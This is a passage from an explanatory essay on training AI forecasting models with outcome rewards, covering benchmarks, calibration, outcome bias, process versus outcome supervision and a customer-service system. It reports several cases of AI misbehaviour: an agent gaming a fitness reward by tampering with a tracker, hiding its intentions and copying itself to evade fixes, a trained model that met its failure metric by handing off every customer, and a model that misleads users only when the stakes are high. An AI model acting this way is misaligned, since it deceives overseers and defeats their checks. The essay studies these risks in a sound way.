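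The evidence on long-range questions is indirect. Nobody can yet grade forecasts about 2028, but anyone can check whether they contradict each other. If a model gives a law a 60% chance of passing by 2028 and a 55% chance of not passing, a bettor could exploit the difference and be certain to win. One measure of inconsistency is based on the size of that certain profit. The table gives it for some of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues devised:

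| What should hold | Qwen3-8B | OpenForecaster-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" fits the forecasts for A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A consequence is at least as likely as its cause | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

According to the main text, training reduced inconsistency by 44% on this measure and by 19% on another that allows for random noise, but the detailed results in the appendix give reductions of 15% and 4%. Results on the simplest check, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, got 46% worse. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that always answers 50% passes all four individual checks in the table.

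Calibration carried over further, to three tests unrelated to forecasting. OpenForecaster-8B's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the original model's did on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). Software could use the stated confidence to replace any answer under 10% with "I do not know". Training on forecasting may simply have lowered the model's stated confidence in general, which would improve calibration on any test where the original model was overconfident. A simple correction to the original model's confidence might do the same, but Chandak and colleagues don't compare the two.

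Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, says that the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at these about a year earlier and is preparing a new test. Outcomes can grade a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true.

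### Where outcome-trained models rank

The institute also runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

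Cassi's system searches for news, combines several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. The institute doesn't mention any training on outcomes in its description. The highest-ranked model known to have had such training was Lightning Rod's Foresight-v3. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026) puts it fourth on 6 July, with a score of 67.7 against the superforecasters' 69.3. On this index, always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. The company says the model runs on a single graphics chip, which is a real advantage if the accuracy holds. It also reports that Foresight-v3 ranked first on Prophet Arena in March 2026, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which covers only the data-series questions, three entries from the company Torchcast led in July. They combine commercial models with some that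 Torchcast trained itself, but the institute doesn't say how.

Market prices are harder to beat than the superforecasters. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. It found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own test models averaged 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would score 70.9. Access to market prices can therefore account for much of a good overall rank.

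*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, also cites a *Financial Times* comparison on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. Some AI bettors report beating market prices. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% from June to September 2026, and a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to the *Hindustan Times*. But people who lost money with similar systems have less reason to publicise their results.

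The Metaculus results support the same conclusion. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on 1 December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been 20 points. One hobbyist built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup in September, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. Mantic's bot beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Cup before the company had trained a model on outcomes.

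Outcome-trained models are among the leaders, but they don't clearly outperform general models with good research tools. These rankings can't isolate the effect of training, because they don't compare each trained model with an untrained copy that uses the same tools. Similarly, Xu and colleagues refuse to combine results from different papers into a ranking because the papers often leave out how the agents worked and what they cost.

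General models also improve quickly without special training. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their improvement at 0.015 Brier points in a year. A training advantage of that size therefore lasts about a year unless the developer repeats the training on a newer model. In its 2026 newsletter, *FutureEval*, Metaculus advises bot makers to choose a current frontier reasoning model.

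Many of the reported leads are smaller still. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B* reports a Brier score of 0.199 for its model on 251 live Polymarket questions from July and August 2025, against 0.205 for OpenAI's o3. If the difference between the two models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference over 251 questions has a standard error of 0.006, the same as the lead. Related questions make the test weaker because forecasts on them, such as five about one election, tend to be right or wrong together. If every question belonged to a group of five with a correlation of 0.5, the 251 would be equivalent to only about 84 independent questions, and the standard error would be 0.011.

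### Better insight or better calibration

A model can improve its score by learning more about events or by stating better probabilities for what it already knew. The second doesn't require new weights. A developer can compare the model's old forecasts with the outcomes and adjust its new forecasts by a formula, for example turning every 90% into 80%. The *AIA Forecaster* system combines searches with statistical corrections of this kind, which didn't require retraining a language model.

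Published figures allow a rough estimate of the gain from such a correction. Suppose a group of forecasts averages 80% but only 60% of the events happen. Subtracting 20 points from each forecast lowers the group's average Brier score by exactly 0.2², or 0.04. Across all groups, the average score falls by at least the square of the expected calibration error.

The Polymarket model that Turtel and colleagues trained beat o1, with a Brier score of 0.190 against 0.202. Correcting o1's calibration error of 0.093 would have lowered its score by at least 0.009 (0.093²), to about 0.193, and removed nearly three quarters of the trained model's lead.

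The same arithmetic can compare a trained model with the model it started from. Correcting the untrained model's calibration would have produced at least 70% of the improvement on the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, over half of the improvement from the Brier reward in the later comparison of scoring rules, and at least about 30% in the hospital and Polymarket studies. These figures are rough because they assume a correction fitted to the test questions, and because chance inflates the measured calibration error in small tests. They still suggest that many of the gains, especially from weak starting points, could have been achieved with much less effort. Lightning Rod Labs advertises a calibration error for *Foresight V4* about 38% below GPT-5's, and a customer could ask how GPT-5 would do after the same kind of correction.

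Correcting forecasts doesn't always help, though. In *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, a Metaculus survey of bot makers from spring 2026, bots whose code pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100% scored somewhat worse than the others. This could be chance, because the survey tested 33 features and none was significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Still, a formula that suits one model or set of questions can easily worsen forecasts for another.

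Better ranking can't come from calibration alone, because a formula that adjusts all forecasts of the same size equally leaves their order unchanged. Better ranking is therefore evidence that the model learned something about the events. The clearest case is the hospital study, in which the model became much better at telling which patients would have the predicted event. In the comparison of scoring rules, ranking improved only slightly.

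OpenForesight provides another kind of evidence, because adjusting a model's confidence never changes the answer it names. In the experiment with 20,000 open-ended questions, attaching 19.3% confidence to every answer from the untrained model would have raised its Brier-type score from −0.009 to 0.037, about half of the total improvement. But training also raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, or about six of the 207 test questions. For Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B, training on OpenForesight raised accuracy by 25 points, far too much to be due to chance.

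Even a real rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean better reasoning. About 65% of the answers in OpenForesight are names of people or places, and the final run went through the questions five times. The model could have learned who was in the news up to April 2025 and used that knowledge on questions about the following summer. Llama also had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of its gain may have come from learning to reason through problems at all, which practice on mathematics might also have taught it.

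Two comparisons would separate these explanations with little extra work. A developer could use the same training outcomes to correct the untrained model's probabilities, then compare its forecasts with the trained model's. The developer could also train another copy on the same news articles, without forecasting, to measure the effect of newer knowledge. Mantic reports neither comparison, and nor do Chandak and colleagues.

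## What a correct prediction leaves unchecked

Suppose a doctor estimates that a patient has an 8% chance of dying in a heart operation and recommends it, and the patient survives. Someone could use this result to judge the forecast, the reasoning behind it, or the decision to operate. One survival is weak evidence about the forecast, but after a thousand such operations the hospital could check whether about 80 patients had died. The reasoning and the decision are harder to judge. The doctor may have reached the right number through a bad argument, and nobody can observe what would have happened to this patient without the operation.

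### Good results from bad reasons

The operation comes from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). The patient is 55 and has had to stop working because of chest pain. Surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. After allowing for the 8% of patients who die from the operation, he can expect at least 13.8 more years with surgery (92% of 15), compared with 10 without it.

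Twenty students rated a physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. The odds were the same in both versions, and the students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the outcome should have made no difference. Across a set of similar medical cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.7. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

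Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be informative. People can learn the odds from a series of similar decisions, just as they can learn what share of an unfamiliar deck is red by drawing cards from it. Outcomes are also reasonable evidence when an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Evaluators of language models can be in this position, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually produced its answer. When Li and colleagues tested models on events the models had probably read about, almost none of the reasoning mentioned those later events.

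Grading a forecast by its outcome checks only the final number. If one rollout gives a bill a 70% chance of passing because similar bills usually pass, and another arrives at 70% because it misread an article, training discourages the misreading only if such errors lead to worse forecasts on other questions.

Bad reasoning can produce good forecasts for a long time. Doctors order blood tests at 3 a.m. when they are worried about a patient, so a hospital model might learn that patients tested at that hour often die. Its forecasts would be accurate until the hospital began testing everyone at night.

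Researchers have measured how training on outcomes alone affects reasoning in law, chess and mathematics, mostly using other language models to judge the reasoning. In *CLARity* (2025), a model trained on the answers to multiple-choice legal cases got more of them right, but its analysis became less consistent with the option it chose. The chess study *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that nearly 70% of one model's predictions contradicted its analysis of the chances of winning. Rewarding the analysis as well as the prediction produced much better reasoning with the same accuracy.

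The results in mathematics are less discouraging. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct attempts by various models, and these attempts earn the same reward as sound ones. It also found that flawed attempts can be a useful stage in learning and become less common as the model improves. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), about 26% of correct answers contained flaws before training and 8% after outcome-only training. Those two percentages come from different sets of answers, so the true improvement may be smaller. For some hard problems, though, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the reasoning behind correct answers stayed poor throughout training.

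The difference probably arises because guesses succeed more often on multiple-choice questions than in mathematics. Chandak and colleagues preferred open-ended forecasting questions to yes-or-no ones for the same reason. A developer who plans to show users a forecaster's reasoning should therefore test that reasoning separately, with a judge that doesn't know how the event turned out.

### Loans that the bank never made

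Decisions raise a further problem because only the chosen action has a result. A bank might use a model to approve or reject applications for a $1,000 loan. The bank earns $200 if the borrower repays and loses $800 if not, so a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have salaries and repay 90% of the time. The other 500 are self-employed and would repay 85% of the time, but the model estimates their chance at 60% and rejects them all.

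A year later, 450 of the 500 borrowers have repaid. The model forecast 90% for them, so it is perfectly calibrated on the outcomes the bank can see. Yet the bank would have earned an average of $50 by lending to each self-employed applicant (0.85 × $200 − 0.15 × $800), or $25,000 in total. Ten more years of records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of them would include a self-employed borrower. If the model were instead too optimistic about the self-employed, the bank would lend to them, see the defaults and correct the model.

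Training with GRPO doesn't solve this. Suppose two rollouts on the same loan application end in "approve" and two end in "reject". If the bank makes the loan, it can grade all four from the outcome, because a rejection would have earned nothing. If it rejects the applicant, it never sees whether they would have repaid, so it can't tell which answer was better.

This problem doesn't arise with share prices. In *FinSMART*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) trained a model to judge whether a news article was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The reward was 2 for the right direction, −1.5 for the opposite direction, and −1 for missing a significant move or predicting one that didn't happen. The price is public whether or not anyone trades on the model's answer, so any answer the model could give can be graded against it.

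The bank can get the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the rejected applicants. If it lends to 50 of the self-employed, about 85% will repay, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That is enough to rule out the model's prediction of 60%, but showing that the rate is above the break-even point of 80% takes about 200 loans. If the model had been right, those 200 loans would have lost an average of $200 each, or $40,000 in total.

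The bank must also weight the results. With 50 random loans to the self-employed, its 550 borrowers repay 89.5% of the time, which is too high for all applicants because most borrowers have salaries. Each self-employed applicant had a one in ten chance of a loan, so the bank should count each of these borrowers ten times. On average this gives (450 + 10 × 42.5)/1,000 = 87.5%, the correct rate for all applicants.

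The bank can also apply this method, *inverse probability weighting*, to old records if staff sometimes made different decisions about similar applicants. It has to know or estimate each applicant's chance of approval, and it learns nothing about groups whose chance was zero. Large weights make the estimate noisy, since one extra default among the 50 counts as ten.

Weighting can also give a wrong estimate when lending decisions depend on something nobody recorded. Suppose that 100 of 500 self-employed applicants would make a good impression at an interview and repay 95% of the time, while the other 400 would repay 82.5% of the time. The true repayment rate for all 500 would be 85%. If a loan officer lent only to 50 of those 100, and the records didn't mention the interviews, weighting would give a rate of 95% for the whole group.

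### Training on steps or on results

AI researchers disagree about how much these problems should discourage training on results. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought better known as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", argues for judging the steps of a system's work instead. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed. Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. For example, a system that reviews medical studies would check each study's participants, design and risk of bias before drawing a conclusion.

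Ought gives two main reasons. Some important tasks have no outcomes to train on in time, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades. And a capable system that is rewarded for a measurement may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. (If someone did heat the Paris temperature sensor, they had the same incentive.)

The essay concedes that training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve its score on that measure, and that this approach has beaten more structured systems in image recognition and language. It argues that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will probably switch in high-stakes uses to judging the steps a system takes, provided someone has already worked out how to do that well.

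In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for judging an AI's actions by their results instead of by "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was good provides a reward "grounded" in the world. A system trained on the expert's ratings can't discover a better recipe that the expert undervalues.

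They extend this argument to reasoning. A system trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and it would have needed experiments to learn otherwise. This is a serious objection to having people judge a system's reasoning steps, because people tend to approve steps that already look right to them.

Experiments in mathematics support judging individual steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but said it was unknown how far this would hold outside mathematics. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), grading whole solutions against a rubric reduced the number of answers reached without valid reasoning from 175 to 50. A mathematical step is valid or invalid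 on its own, but there is no such standard for how much weight a forecaster should give an opinion poll. A judge would do better to check simpler things, such as whether the forecaster reported the poll accurately.

Training on results also requires a measurement that matches what people want. Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement is enough, so they propose a reward that combines several according to the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter. If the user is unhappy with the results, the system adjusts the combination. They compare this to people changing a target when they see others gaming it, and say the approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also suggest that waiting for real-world results could slow AI self-improvement.

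*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) replies that an agent could earn the fitness reward by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Developers can fix such behaviour in today's systems after they see it, but Byrnes argues that a more capable agent would anticipate the fix and plan to evade it, for instance by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. This is a prediction about future agents, but it identifies a real weakness in a plan that relies on correcting mistakes afterwards.

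The objection applies less to forecasters. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records scores higher whenever the tracker shows more. A model that forecasts the step count can score just as well by correctly predicting a low count, so its reward gives it no incentive to tamper with the tracker unless it can influence events. But it still forecasts steps rather than fitness, and people have to decide how much the steps matter.

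Ought describes a compromise for business advice that would suit such a forecaster. The system proposes only actions that look sensible to people in advance, and a model trained on outcomes predicts which will do best on a long-term measure.

### A customer-service system that uses both

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both steps and results while serving real customers. It handles complaints for Keeta, the Chinese company Meituan's food-delivery service, in seven regions. Meituan wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model of its own. It first trained Google's open model Gemma-4-31B on past conversations, mostly GPT-5.4's, then had it learn from its own failures.

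An outside AI model screens the new model's conversations around the clock. When one looks suspicious, an AI analyst compares it with the order records and company rules, and a separate AI reviewer challenges the analysis. A failure counts as confirmed only if the reviewer agrees and the evidence identifies the specific point where the model went wrong. A customer's low rating is never enough on its own. Unclear cases stay out of training, and some go to people for review. The AIs doing these checks don't see which version of the model wrote the replies.

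The system then looks for the cause. If a tool returned bad data or the company's instructions were wrong, staff fix those instead of retraining the model. If the model was at fault, another AI rewrites the first wrong decision, using only facts the model had at the time so that it isn't held to a standard it couldn't have met. For example, if the order system showed "not picked up" and the model told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, the rewrite can remove that claim but can't add what the company learned later.

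Training uses a second copy of the model, which sees the diagnosis and the correction. The model being trained answers without seeing them, and training shifts its word probabilities towards the copy's. Jiang and colleagues chose not to train on customer satisfaction because few customers leave ratings and a bad rating may reflect a late courier or bad food.

The company considers outcomes when deciding whether to release a new version of the model. The new version first handles 559 simulated cases, in which a refund counts only if the simulated order system carried it out, regardless of what the model told the customer. AI inspectors also check these conversations for failures. If the combined score is at least as high as the current version's, the new version serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and the company compares customer satisfaction with the two models. A person must approve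 the final release.

| | First version | After five rounds | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Confirmed failures | 6.4% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Customer satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | – |

The final lead in satisfaction is not statistically significant, so the two models are about equal on that measure. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the service's running cost per order by 70.5%.

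One failed experiment shows why the company needs both checks. Jiang and colleagues trained another version on the same corrections with DPO. Its confirmed failure rate was only 1.9%, slightly lower than the released model's, because it handed customers to human staff immediately, which left few decisions to criticise. However, it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

Inspection results and customer ratings can also diverge. After the first round of training, confirmed failures fell by about a third, but the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 grew from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Few customers had left ratings by then, so the increase in the gap could be due to chance.

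The improvement in confirmed failures is also uncertain. The released model had 11 confirmed failures in the simulated cases, but luck may have lowered that count, because the researchers chose the model from four variants that they scored on the same cases. The inspectors can miss failures, and the researchers haven't yet reported how well the inspectors' verdicts agree with human ones.

### Judgements that people cannot assess

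Grading by outcomes could become more valuable as AI models give advice that people can't evaluate. A finance ministry may not be able to follow a model's analysis of a tax change, but it can ask the model to forecast next year's revenue and employment, then compare the forecasts with the actual figures. After enough forecasts, the ministry would know how far to trust them.

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence about rare ones. If a model misleads its users at random in one answer out of 1,000, it has a 37% chance of giving 1,000 honest answers in a row. A model that misleads them only when the stakes are high could still answer every low-stakes test question honestly.

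Many fields also have few outcomes that a program can check. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across different fields, and only one was in law, economics, history, philosophy or clinical decision-making, although models score between 68% and 81% on knowledge tests in those subjects. Later events could provide some of the missing grades. For example, a legal ruling could be graded by whether a higher court overturns it, but an unjust ruling can survive an appeal.

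Correct forecasts don't settle questions of value. Suppose a model predicts that a lower speed limit will prevent five serious injuries a year and add two minutes to the average journey, and both predictions come true. The city still has to decide whether the safer roads are worth the slower journeys. A survey could grade a forecast of whether residents approve, but it couldn't settle that question, because a majority might approve of a policy that is unfair to everyone else.

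For the gravest harms, an outcome would be informative but would come too late. If a model gives a type of virus experiment a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, checking that figure with reasonable precision would take about 10,000 experiments, which would start about ten pandemics if the figure were right. A developer could train the model on smaller accidents, such as laboratory infections that don't spread, but large accidents may have different causes. People therefore have to judge the reasoning and the safeguards before they allow the experiment.
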